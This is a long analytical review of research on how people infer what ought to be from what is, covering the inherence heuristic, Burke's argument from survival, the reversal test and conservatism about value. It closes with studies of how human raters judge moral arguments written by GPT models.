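The experiment with 48 children avoids some of these problems, because the researchers explained the same facts they then asked about. Each child heard inherent explanations for three facts and extrinsic explanations for another three. For example, some children heard that brides wear white because white is really bright, and others heard that an important queen wore white and everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged .74 after inherent explanations and .66 after extrinsic ones.

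Calling white "really bright" may also make it more appealing, so perhaps the children just responded to the praise. Tworek and Cimpian checked this by asking 22 of the children how fun each fact was, and the effect remained after they adjusted for the answers. But 22 children are very few, and a colour can be attractive without being fun. The researchers also excluded 11 other children who couldn't recall the explanations, so the result applies only to children who could.

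Even if explanations do affect approval, they may not do so in the way that Tworek and Cimpian propose. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the effect of the experiment on that step (a) by the link between that step and the final outcome (b):

indirect effect = a × b

For adults, the intermediate step was the preference for inherent explanations. With a = −0.26 and b = 0.27, the indirect effect was −0.07, about half of the total effect on approval. For children, the intermediate step was how unchangeable the facts seemed, and the indirect effect was −0.06, out of a total effect of −0.15.

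The random assignment of explanations supports a, but the evidence for b is only correlational. Children who find facts unchangeable may also approve of them for some other reason, or may resist changing them because they approve of them. The question order couldn't rule this out, because some participants in both experiments answered the ought questions before those about the intermediate step.

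The intermediate steps also seem to include value judgments. Adults completed the Inherence Heuristic Scale. Cimpian and Salomon quote items from a scale of that name, such as "It seems right that black is the color associated with funerals". If the adults rated items like this one, the link between the intermediate step and approval is partly a link between two measures of approval. A better measure would ask only why people wear black at funerals.

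The ought measures were not very consistent either. Psychologists measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which usually runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Many researchers look for at least .7, but the ought measures in the pizza study and the last three studies ranged from .58 to .63. With six items, an alpha of .58 implies an average correlation between items of only about .19. So a person who approves of eating pizza is only slightly more likely than others to approve of driving to work, and the average of the six ratings is a poor measure of any general tendency to infer ought from is.

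This inconsistency can't explain the positive results, since random noise usually weakens a correlation. If noise were the only problem, the true correlation in the pizza study would be about .43 instead of the observed .30. The greater worry is that people's approval of a habit depends mostly on the habit itself. Their views on driving, for instance, probably have more to do with traffic and pollution than with how they explain customs.

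Tworek and Cimpian chose harmless topics so that theories about harm or fairness couldn't explain the answers, so their studies provide little evidence about serious wrongs such as slavery. Even for pizza and coffee, adults who hadn't read extrinsic explanations gave an average rating less than one point above the middle of the nine-point scale, which is closer to indifference than to a belief that people ought to eat pizza. Still, extrinsic explanations are a possible aid to raters because a sentence or two of history is easy to add.

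### Objections from other psychologists

Cimpian and Salomon think that essentialism, the belief that categories such as lions or women have a hidden essence, develops out of the inherence heuristic. Some of the commentaries published with their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* concern essentialism. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2014), for example, find the proposal promising for adults but less convincing as an account of child development and evolution. This dispute matters little for is-to-ought inferences, which could depend on inherent explanations even if essentialism has another origin.

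The objections to the heuristic itself are more relevant. Hampton (2014), in *The inherence heuristic is inherent in humans*, argues that the idea is too broad. Cimpian and Salomon's article applies it to subjects as different as criminal punishment, political loyalty and the word "giraffe". Hampton also argues that they risk using their own heuristic to support it, since they explain a pattern in human thinking by a built-in feature of the mind.

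Cimpian and Salomon describe a testable prediction of this broad theory. If a single habit of explanation lies behind all these beliefs, people who think that "giraffe" is an especially fitting name should also find customs such as diamond engagement rings natural. Among about 126 students, the correlation was .31, and it hardly changed after adjusting for how much people like certainty and enjoy thinking. This supports a common cause, but that cause may not be a habit of explanation, because a general feeling that things are fine as they are would produce the same correlation.

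*The inherent bias in positing an inherence heuristic* (2014) objects that some of the examples don't fit Cimpian and Salomon's definition of an inherent feature. One might say the same about roses, since their beauty arguably depends on the people who admire them. Cimpian and Salomon concede that the line between inherent and other features isn't always clear. Sneezing into one's elbow, for instance, is a social convention, but it also works because of how germs spread. They reply that unclear cases don't stop people from relying too much on inherent features in clear ones. That reply is sufficient for roses, because the contrast between beauty and import costs is clear.

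The same commentary suggests that people may rely on built-in features without a special heuristic, since looking for such features first is sensible if they usually do explain how things behave. Cimpian and Salomon point out that a pattern alone doesn't reveal its cause, so something must lead people to prefer one kind of explanation. But that preference could come from experience. To show that it is a bias, researchers need cases in which they know the right explanation.

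*Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation* (Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian, 2025) examines major changes of theory in the history of Western science and finds that early theories favoured inherent properties, while later ones more consistently included extrinsic factors. In experiments, 275 scientists from leading departments also relied on inherent properties more than established science does when they explained unfamiliar phenomena. This is good evidence that the preference for inherent properties goes beyond what the facts justify, although it concerns explanations and not judgments about what ought to be.

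Yzerbyt and Demoulin (2014), in *Inherence heuristic versus essentialism*, argue that the evidence was insufficient and question the proposed mechanism. The first complaint was fair in 2014, because Cimpian and Salomon acknowledged that they were reinterpreting evidence that had mostly been gathered for other purposes. Later experiments tested the proposal directly, but they provide stronger support for the bias in explanation than for the step from explanation to approval.

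Two commentaries stress culture. O'Connor and Joffe (2014), in *The social aetiology of essentialist beliefs*, argue that Cimpian and Salomon undervalue social experience. Andrew Baron doubts that the bias is innate or universal, because most of the people studied live in rich Western countries. Cimpian and Salomon's article already allows that culture makes some explanations come to mind more easily, and Renoux and colleagues add that the Western idea of people as independent individuals may strengthen the bias. But these replies treat culture as an influence on how strong the bias is. Baron questions whether people everywhere have it at all, and studies of children in Illinois and France can't settle that.

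### Explaining by purpose

People may approve of giving roses more because a beautiful gift serves a purpose than because beauty is built into a rose. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022) develop this idea for animals in *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts*. Someone who learns that most zebras have stripes may assume that the stripes do something useful, such as hiding zebras from predators. That purpose gives them a standard, which a striped zebra would meet better than a plain one. The bridge premise is then roughly "an animal should have whatever helps it".

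To test this, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo showed 97 adults pictures of four invented kinds of animal. Individuals of each kind varied in one feature, such as the number of spots, and participants learned which version was most common. When asked why it was common, 45% mentioned a function, such as camouflage. Participants strongly agreed that the animals ought to have the common version. The theory predicts that those who mentioned a function would agree more strongly than the rest, but they didn't. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo suggest that ratings were so close to the ends of the scale that they left little room for a difference.

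Their next experiment, with 197 adults, used less extreme differences in frequency and varied the cause of the pattern. Half the participants read that the animals lived undisturbed in their natural habitat. The others read that people had bred the animals in captivity and that a temporary accident, such as a broken egg incubator, had produced the current mix. Participants mentioned a function in 78% of explanations for the wild animals but only 11% for the captive ones. They also agreed more strongly that the wild animals ought to have the common feature. In two further experiments, the researchers changed the functional explanations directly, and people's ought judgments changed too.

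These results show that what people think ought to be depends on the cause of a pattern as well as its frequency. They don't refute Tworek and Cimpian's account, because a broken incubator is an extrinsic explanation, so both accounts predict less approval. The children's wedding experiment is equally ambiguous, because copying a queen is an extrinsic reason to wear white and also gives the colour no obvious purpose.

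An experiment with roses could separate the two accounts. Some participants would read that people give roses because the deep red catches the eye, which is an inherent explanation but includes no real benefit. Others would read that people give roses because everyone else does, so nobody can mistake the message, which is an extrinsic explanation but includes a purpose. The first group should approve of the custom more if inherent features matter most, and the second group should approve more if purpose matters most.

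Each account may also be right about a different subject. People readily assume that evolution or a creator gave animals useful features, but they know that many customs are arbitrary. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo limit their claims to living things.

They also asked what people mean by "ought". Participants rated whether an animal ought to have a feature, whether having it would be best for the animal, whether something was wrong with an animal that lacked it, and whether such an animal had done something wrong. Their ought ratings were closest to their ratings of what would be best for the animal and furthest from their ratings of wrongdoing, which makes sense because a zebra doesn't choose its stripes. "Should people give roses?" could similarly mean "Are roses a good way to please someone?" Tworek and Cimpian partly addressed this ambiguity by also asking whether giving roses is right or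 wrong. People's average answers to the two questions correlated at .63, so they were related but not interchangeable.

### Rich Blarks and poor Orps

Inherent explanations can do more harm when the pattern is an inequality. Larisa Hussak and Cimpian studied this in 2015 with an invented planet, Teeku, where one group, the Blarks, is much richer than another, the Orps. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Easy explanations for life's inequities lead to support for the status quo*, most participants chose explanations based on traits, such as the Blarks being smarter or working harder. Those who did were also more likely to consider inequality fair, both on Teeku and in their own society. This was true of adults and of children aged 4, 5 and 8.

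Because the planet Teeku is invented, nobody has a place in its society to feel anxious or guilty about, so the motive behind system justification shouldn't affect the answers. Young children also know little about their own position in society. Hussak and Cimpian accept that the motive exists, but think it is only part of the explanation. Their account could also help explain why Americans thought better of the Indian caste system when it seemed older, if a long history makes a hierarchy look like a product of the groups' traits. This is an extrapolation, because the Americans in the caste study weren't asked to explain the system.

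However, adults' motives about their own society could still influence their answers. Someone who wants to believe that rich Americans earned their money may give the same answer about Blarks out of habit or for consistency, and the correlation alone can't rule this out. *An early-emerging explanatory heuristic underlies the tendency to defend the status quo* (Hussak, 2015), a thesis on the same project, reports four studies that include both correlational and experimental evidence that explanations affect support for the status quo. Later research with 784 adults and children extended the idea to political attitudes and again found that changing people's explanations affected their views.

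Participants who called the inequality fair may have believed that the Blarks worked harder and relied on the unstated premise that people who work harder deserve more. Many people would accept that premise if someone stated it, but participants had no evidence that the Blarks worked harder. This error differs from inferring that the inequality was fair merely because it existed, and pointing out the missing value premise would not correct it.

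Replacing an inherent explanation with an extrinsic one doesn't always make people less accepting of inequality. *Structural explanations for inequality reduce children's biases and promote rectification only if they implicate the high-status group* (2023) reports that children saw a hierarchy as more unfair when they learned that the high-status group had created the structures behind it. Children who heard about the structures but not their creators also understood that the inequality was structural, but this understanding didn't have the same effect on their judgments. The children seem to have needed someone to blame, or at least a reason to think the structures were unjust.

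*Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities Helps Children View Low-Status Groups as Structurally Disadvantaged Rather Than Personally Inferior* (2021) adds that structural explanations can also support stereotypes and ideas about how members of a group should be. For example, someone may know that a law keeps women out of a profession and still come to think women belong elsewhere.

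## When existence, age or commonness is evidence of value

The experiments on existence, age and commonness mostly show that these facts affect people's judgments, but few show that people give them too much weight. A student who trusts acupuncture more after reading that it is 2,000 years old may be reasoning well, if people tend to abandon useless treatments. Before calling the student biased, we need some idea of how much a long history should count.

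### Burke's argument from survival

Edmund Burke opposed the French revolutionaries' attempt to redesign their society from first principles. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he argued that any one person's stock of reason is small, while an old institution draws on the experience of many generations. In his view, people who can't see the point of such an institution should therefore hesitate before abolishing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scepticism about reason underlies the historically most important kind of self-conscious conservatism. O'Hara's *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value* (2016) defends a version that derives caution about change from the limits of human knowledge. This version is an attitude to values that other people hold too, so it doesn't require distinctively conservative values.

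Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the argument needs:

P(good | survived) = P(survived | good) × P(good) / [P(survived | good) × P(good) + P(survived | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose that a practice is as likely to be good as bad before we know its age, and that good practices survive a century with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.4. Then the probability that a surviving practice is good is

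(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

If 80 of 100 good practices and 40 of 100 bad ones survive, the share of good practices rises from half to two thirds. Survival is therefore evidence that a practice is good, though a third of the survivors are still bad.

Suppose that bad practices survive as often as good ones, because they serve people with the power to protect them. Then 80 of each kind survive, and the probability that a surviving practice is good stays at 0.5. If 90 of the bad ones survived, it would fall to 0.47, and age would count slightly against a practice. Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters, so even when a practice was very unlikely to last, its survival is no evidence that it is good unless a bad practice was even less likely to last.

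A contributor to a Liberty Fund (2020) exchange compares the survival of social practices with biological evolution, which can favour behaviour that helps an individual at the expense of the species. Some practices may similarly exist only because they are good at maintaining and spreading themselves. The contributor grants that such practices can't be harmful enough to destroy their society. Burke can therefore safely conclude only that an old practice is probably not catastrophic.

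Each further century of survival may add little evidence that a practice is good. If each century were an independent test, the original numbers would raise the probability that the practice is good from 0.67 after one century to 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three. Now suppose that a third of bad practices have powerful protectors and survive each century with probability 0.8, while the rest survive with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so the probability after one century is again 0.67. By then most of the unprotected bad practices have disappeared, and the protected ones survive at the same rate as good ones. The probability therefore rises only to 0.73 after two centuries and 0.74 after three, and it never exceeds 0.75. If medical treatments are similar, a student should trust a 250-year-old treatment nearly as much as a 2,000-year-old one.

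Commonness works in a similar way, but it matters whether people chose independently. Suppose ten neighbours all own the same lawnmower, and each had a 60% chance of picking the better of two models. If they chose separately, the probability that they have the better one is about 98%. If nine of them copied the first, it is 60%, the same as if only one person had bought it.

### Where the value comes in

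This use of Bayes' rule still needs a bridge premise to get from facts to values, and the survival rates contain one. Someone who thinks that 80% of good practices survive, but only 40% of bad ones, must already have a standard for sorting practices into good and bad, which is a value claim. Their belief that practices meeting the standard last longer is a factual claim that historians could check. Two people who agree on all the history may still disagree about the survival rates, because they sort practices differently. Someone who values social order above all will count many old hierarchies as good and conclude that good practices are very durable, while someone who cares most about equality will see the same hierarchies as evidence that bad practices last.

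The formula also shows why survival shouldn't change our verdict on a practice that we have strong independent reasons to condemn. If what we know about slavery's victims leaves only a 1% chance that it was good, its survival raises this to about 2% with the original numbers. Slavery is therefore a less awkward example for Burke than it first seems, because he can say that its age was some evidence in its favour but that the evidence against it was overwhelming.

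Even a practice that is probably good may not be worth keeping, because an alternative may be better. Burke could reply that a proposed replacement is untested, so keeping the practice is safer. That is fair when nothing else is known about the replacement, but reformers usually have some evidence, such as how a similar law has worked in another country.

### From a goal to an "ought"

People also infer what someone should do from what an action would achieve. For example, when they hear that olive oil will improve a recipe, they conclude that the cook should add it. In 2015 Shira Elqayam and colleagues published a theory of this inference, which they call deontic introduction. The inference introduces a "deontic" word, such as "should" or "must", into a conclusion when the premises contain none. Evans and Elqayam explain in *How and why we reason from is to ought* (2018) that people assume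 a goal, such as a tasty dinner, and transfer its value to the action that serves it.

In the experiments, participants read a short story and a conditional such as "if Tom cooks with this olive oil, his dinner will taste better", then rated how strongly conclusions such as "Tom should use the oil" and "Tom must not use the oil" followed. They tended to infer "should" from good outcomes and "should not" from bad ones. They were less sure of the conclusion when the researchers removed the causal link, as with the fake malaria pills. The same happened when the researchers added a bad outcome, such as Tom having an allergic reaction, or brought in a competing rule by saying that the oil came from farms that harm the environment.

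People who respond like this are rightly treating a fact as a defeasible reason, and they drop the conclusion when its support is removed. The results are good evidence that many everyday is-to-ought inferences are sensible. But the stories included an outcome and a goal, and "people have always done this" includes neither. To test whether people treat age as carefully, researchers could tell some participants that an old custom lasted because the authorities flogged anyone who broke it. If approval fell, the participants had probably been treating the custom's survival as evidence of something else, and if it didn't, they may have been treating age as a merit in itself.

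The inference is also only as good as the assumed goal. A burglar who wants to avoid arrest should wear gloves, but it doesn't follow that anyone should burgle. In the study about Ben and the tribe with scurvy, Elqayam and colleagues found that information that undermined the case for changing the diet lowered ratings of whether Ben should change it and whether changing it would be right. It had no significant effect on judgments that he should respect the tribe's religious beliefs. The researchers conclude that deontic introduction underlies moral judgments based on consequences but not those based on fixed duties. However, doubts about whether fruit would help are no reason to respect the tribe's beliefs less, so we would expect this pattern even if people formed both judgments in the same way.

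Evans and Elqayam also suggest why people make these inferences. In their view, humans share with other animals an "old mind" that repeats what has worked before, and also have a distinctively developed "new mind" that imagines the future and forms rules for reaching goals. This explanation is much more speculative than the experiments. If it is right, a preference for the familiar could have a sensible origin. Someone who takes the same safe path home every night has direct evidence that it works for them, which they lack for a custom whose harms fall on other people.

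### Do people think wrong practices end because they are wrong?

Burke's argument requires bad practices to be less durable than good ones. Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are ethical explanations explanatory?*, provide some evidence on whether ordinary people believe this. They asked 220 American adults to explain one of four changes: the end of slavery, votes for women, same-sex marriage or the possible end of the death penalty. Participants rated four explanations from 1 (poor) to 7 (good). For votes for women, these were that denying women the vote is morally wrong (the ethical explanation), that people came to believe it was wrong, that World War I brought women into men's jobs and gave them a public voice, and that it became legal for women to vote (a deliberately circular explanation).

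Participants gave the ethical explanations an average of 3.90, compared with 2.69 for the circular ones. They rated the social and economic explanations highest. In a second study, 293 people rated how satisfying the explanations were, giving the ethical ones an average of 4.31 and the circular ones 2.38. The midpoint of both scales was 4, so on average participants found "because it was wrong" a middling explanation.

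People rated ethical explanations of why a practice ended higher if they believed in moral progress and, on most measures, if they believed in moral truths that don't depend on opinion. These beliefs did not reliably predict ratings of the explanation that "people came to believe it was wrong". Some participants therefore seem to mean that the wrongness itself helped to end the practice. But the statistical models explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in ratings.

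Someone who thinks that slavery ended because it was wrong presumably thinks that wrong practices are less likely to last. They might then infer that a practice that still exists is probably not wrong. Lewry and colleagues did not test this inference, since they asked only about practices that had ended or might end. Someone who believes in moral progress could also take a custom's age as evidence against it, because it comes from a time when people were morally worse.

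Philosophers disagree about whether wrongness can cause anything. As Lewry and colleagues report, Gilbert Harman sees no plausible mechanism by which a moral fact could change a society, while Andrés Luco proposes that injustice makes people unhappy, which leads to unrest and then to campaigns for reform. Luco's mechanism would make unjust practices less durable, as Burke's argument requires, but only where the victims can protest. This is a problem for anyone who uses a practice's age to silence its critics, because if Luco is right, age is evidence of value only in societies where people listen to complaints.

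Two further studies bear on whether people notice unstated premises. In one, 328 participants read statements by pairs of characters. One character in each pair gave an explanation, such as that the death penalty will end because it is wrong. For some participants, the other character said only that the death penalty is wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, these participants were more confident that the character who gave the explanation believed in moral progress (4.17, compared with 3.33). So people can identify a belief that an explanation relies on but doesn't state. However, the researchers had defined moral progress for them and asked about it directly, which made the assumption much easier to identify than it would have been unprompted.

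### The reversal test

Burke's argument asks people to trust what exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask them to justify that trust. Their main example is a safe and affordable technology that raises human intelligence. Many critics expect it to make society worse, perhaps by increasing inequality or helping people to invent weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no, which leads to the following argument:

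1. Raising average intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. Lowering it would also make things worse overall.
3. So the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Average intelligence could take many values, and few of these are local optima.
5. So, unless there is some special reason to think otherwise, the present level is probably not one.

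Critics who accept the first two premises then need to give the special reason. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. The test doesn't show that enhancement would be good, since critics could also answer it by rejecting the second premise. For example, the philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents more control over their children. He also seems to think that parents already have too much control, so his objection may pass the test.

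One possible special reason to favour a trait's current level is that evolution has already found the best one. This is Burke's argument applied to biology, and Bostrom and Ord specify when it works. The trait must play the same role today as it did for our distant ancestors, its drawbacks must not have changed, and evolution must have had time to find the best level. What helped people to reproduce must also make lives go well now. These conditions may hold for the size of the heart relative to the body, but they fail for a sweet tooth, which was useful when food was scarce but is harmful where sugary food is plentiful. Bostrom and Ord argue that they fail for intelligence too, because abstract reasoning brings greater rewards in modern life and food for a larger brain is now easy to get.

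Bostrom and Ord also consider other defences of the status quo. Switching costs could justify keeping average height as it is, because clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people of the present size. Risk could justify leaving things alone if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. But more intelligent people might also prevent disasters, so it isn't clear whether enhancing intelligence would raise or lower the overall risk. A third defence is that we should benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom and Ord reply that those people could also gain from enhancement, directly or through the help of a more capable younger generation.

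The fourth premise is weakest when people have been adjusting something for years. A family that keeps its thermostat at 20 degrees and rejects both 19 and 21 is probably not biased, because it has tried both and gone back to 20. The same may be true of a council that has raised and lowered a speed limit in response to accidents. Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can often meet the test's challenge, but Clarke (2016) argues that they overlook one way of doing so and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

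They also treat a change of mind after the test as a sign that the earlier judgment was biased, but a critic of enhancement may change their mind because the test made them think of benefits they had overlooked. In that case, the earlier judgment was due to missing information rather than a preference for what exists.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, makes a more basic objection, suggesting that the inclination behind status quo bias probably has some lasting adaptive value. But this is also an argument from survival, so it has to meet the same conditions. Caution about change may have helped people who lived close to starvation but may be a poor guide for people who can easily reverse a mistake.

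### The double reversal test

Switching costs and risks are hard to weigh without relying on intuition again, and the intuition may be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test, which uses a story about a poisoned water supply:

1. A chemical gets into the water and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount. It would be good to use the therapy.
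2. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. The therapy still works, so intelligence will rise above its original level. It would be bad to prevent this, for instance by putting more poison in the water.
3. Letting intelligence rise in this way has the same consequences as using the therapy in a society that was never poisoned.
4. So it would be good to use the therapy even without the poison.

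At the second step of the story, the two meanings of "status quo" lead to different choices. People who want to preserve the current level of intelligence have to add poison, while people who want to let events take their course have to accept the rise. The judgment at this step also reflects switching costs and risks, because schools and tax rules would have to adapt to cleverer people here too.

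A critic could question the third premise, since people in the story have had years to get used to the idea of the therapy. Bostrom and Ord think this could make only a small difference, and they seem right. The second premise is less secure. People would have to do something drastic to prevent the rise but nothing to allow it, so their reluctance to add poison could come partly from omission bias. Bostrom and Ord concede that acting and allowing may differ morally, and limit their argument to consequences. But people who consult their intuitions may not be able to judge the consequences separately from the act.

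A small change to the story would test whether omission bias explains people's choice. Suppose an engineer has to press one of two buttons, one that flushes out the remaining chemical and one that keeps it in the supply. If people still choose to flush it out, omission bias can't be the explanation. They would then need to say why a rise in intelligence is welcome after a poisoning but not before one.

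### Keeping something because it is already there

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, leaves irrationality out of the definition and asks when a preference for the status quo is rational. To identify such a preference, Nebel suggests imagining that the preferred option were not the status quo. If someone would still prefer it, the preference probably rests on the option's other features. Otherwise, they prefer it at least partly because it is the status quo, but they may have a good reason to. For example, a person who takes a law's age as evidence that it works should become less confident that it works on learning that it is new.

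Nebel gives an example in which no good reason to keep the status quo seems to remain. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie would change every sign and give every driver vivid memories of always having driven on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because the country drives there now.

The case is different if the existing thing is valuable. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. In Cohen's view, someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make room for a slightly better one has valued the first only for the beauty it contained. Cohen distinguishes between valuing a thing as the particular thing it is and valuing it for its special relation to oneself, as one might value a grandmother's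 ring. He adds that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, Cohen concentrates on valuing things as the particular things they are.

Nebel illustrates this idea with the Book of Job, in which God lets Job's children die and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as wonderful, Job has reason to regret the loss of the first ones. Nebel then applies the idea to the reversal test. A critic of cognitive enhancement could say that raising intelligence would destroy something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life, and that lowering it would do the same. This gives the critic a reason to reject both changes without claiming that the present level is best on other grounds. Nebel considers this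 only a partial defense, because the benefits of higher intelligence may outweigh the loss.

Burke and Cohen therefore defend the status quo in different ways. Burke uses survival as evidence that a thing is good, while Cohen thinks we must already know that a thing is good before its existence gives us a reason to keep it. Cohen's principle does not support inferring from the existence of caste that caste is just, and Nebel stresses that it gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. It also does little to justify the preferences in the experiments on existence bias. For example, a student may prefer a requirement of 32 credit hours because it is the current one, but the requirement has little value of its own to preserve.

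Cohen's principle has problems even for valuable things. Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that we have no reason to preserve a beautiful sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. The principle also doesn't explain why we should restore things. Suppose a forger's version of a lost book by Aristotle has some value of its own, and we could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. The principle gives us a reason to keep the forgery but none to recover the original.

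Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's alternative, on which the reason to preserve a thing comes from our attachment to it. Nebel also proposes another, which limits the reason to things that can themselves fare well or badly, such as Job's children. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that some things have features that directly warrant conservation, without appealing to the status quo.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen has merely turned status quo bias into a principle. The worry is serious because the bias and the principle both predict that people will prefer whichever of two equally fine statues already exists, so we can't tell from that preference which is at work. If bias would produce the intuition anyway, the intuition is weaker evidence for the principle. The objection is less convincing in Job's case, because few people would stop grieving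 for a child after learning about status quo bias, or think that they should. The principle is most convincing for people and close relationships, and less convincing for institutions that exist to serve a purpose.

### How to tell a reasonable inference from a biased one

Suppose a resident defends the Sunday closure of a market street by saying it has lasted fifty years. How reasonable this is depends mainly on whether a harmful closure would have ended by now. It probably would have if shopkeepers could complain and the council had to renew the closure every few years. But if the closure suited a landowner who controlled the council, it would have lasted even if it harmed others. Also, a closure that worked when few people shopped on Sundays may not work now.

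If the resident says instead that most towns close their market streets, we should ask whether those towns tried it separately or copied a neighbour. If the resident rejects both a longer and a shorter closure, the reversal test requires them to explain why the present hours would be best. They could answer that the council adjusted the hours after complaints, but it isn't enough to say that the hours have always been the same.

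Age should count for less when better evidence is available. Someone who has read a careful study of how the closure affected trade and accidents can learn little more from the fact that it has lasted. So it is more troubling when age changes people's opinion of a painting they can see than when it changes their opinion of a treatment they have never tried.

A resident who took the closure's survival as evidence of its value should become less confident after learning about the landowner. If they don't, they may have another reason for supporting it, such as attachment to a street where they played as a child. That can be a reasonable ground for keeping the closure, as Cohen and Scheffler would argue, but the resident then has to say what is valuable about it and can't rely on its age.

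Finally, a person can draw the right kind of inference and still take it too far. Researchers could check this by asking people how likely they think useful and useless treatments are to survive. Suppose a student thinks a useful treatment has a 50% chance of lasting 2,000 years and a useless one has a 25% chance. If the student starts out 50% confident that acupuncture is useful, learning that it is 2,000 years old should raise that confidence to 67%. If it rises to 90%, the student has given age too much weight, judging by their own estimates. Without questions like these, an experiment can show that age raised people's ratings, but not that it raised them too much.

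## Whether human raters notice the leap in moral arguments written by AI

Several research teams have asked people to judge moral arguments or advice from AI, usually alongside something a person wrote. Raters who didn't know the source mostly thought the AI's text was at least as good. But none of the teams asked raters whether an argument was missing a premise. Their studies measured how much people like AI's moral arguments, which is a poor guide to how closely people check them.

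### What researchers asked the raters

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used ten short stories about misbehaviour. In five, somebody did harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and in the other five, somebody only broke a convention, such as by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and undergraduates in a philosophy course explained why each act was or was not wrong. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but took the first answer GPT-4 gave.

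A sample of US adults then compared the two answers to each story. The analysis covers 286 of the 299 who finished the survey, and only seven of the 286 guessed that AI had written some of the text. For each pair, raters compared the answers on ten qualities, such as which response they agreed with more and which author seemed more intelligent, or said they had no preference. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a rater chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. It leaves out bias and emotion, where any difference could be due to chance.

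| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 pairs | The lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 1.13 |
| More rational | 2.40 | 0.86 |
| Rater agrees more | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| A better person | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 (could be chance) | 0.00 |

The overall effect was large (r = 0.64). Here, r measures how consistently raters leaned towards GPT-4, not the correlation between two traits. But GPT-4's lead was modest. Averaged over all ten qualities, the median rater chose GPT-4 in only 1.4 more pairs than they chose the student.

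The phrase "more rational" is the closest these questions come to addressing logic. But a passage can seem rational because it is calm, even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. When the researchers sorted raters' later comments, they treated "rational" as the opposite of "emotional".

The two answers about the robbery show why the ratings are hard to interpret. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, but did not say that hurting innocent people is wrong. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety, which comes closer to stating a bridge premise. A rater might have preferred GPT-4's answer for that reason, or because its phrase "personal autonomy" sounds educated. A careful rater could also have noticed the student's missing premise and not minded, because nearly everyone accepts it.

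The stories about conventions would be a better place to look for a leap, since people may be tempted to defend a dress code by saying that most people follow it. GPT-4's median lead was smaller on these stories (0.4 out of five pairs) than on those about harmful acts (0.9). However, the researchers did not check which answers argued from what is common to what is right, so we can't tell whether such arguments affected the lead.

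Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with a stronger competitor than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 US adults preferred moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo to those of ordinary people, though the differences were small.

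The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to treat such findings with caution because the questions people send to "The Ethicist" are so difficult. That difficulty is a good reason to be cautious about ratings of "morally correct" in particular. On questions that divide philosophers, a member of the public who calls some advice correct is probably reporting agreement with it, and someone who agrees with a conclusion has little reason to look for gaps in the argument.

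Two papers from 2026 extended this research, though with models that were already old. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) again compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, on 20 dilemmas. When 212 people saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's as more useful 53.7% of the time. But useful advice can still contain a leap, as in "Most people in your position tell their sister, so tell her," which is clear and easy to act on.

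In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) came closer to separating an argument from its conclusion. They showed 153 people yes-or-no answers, each with a written justification, to dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Some answers came from people and some from two versions of GPT-3.5. Raters agreed more with the models on dilemmas where someone must do harm in person (d = 0.49), but more with people on questions with no moral stakes (d = 0.58).

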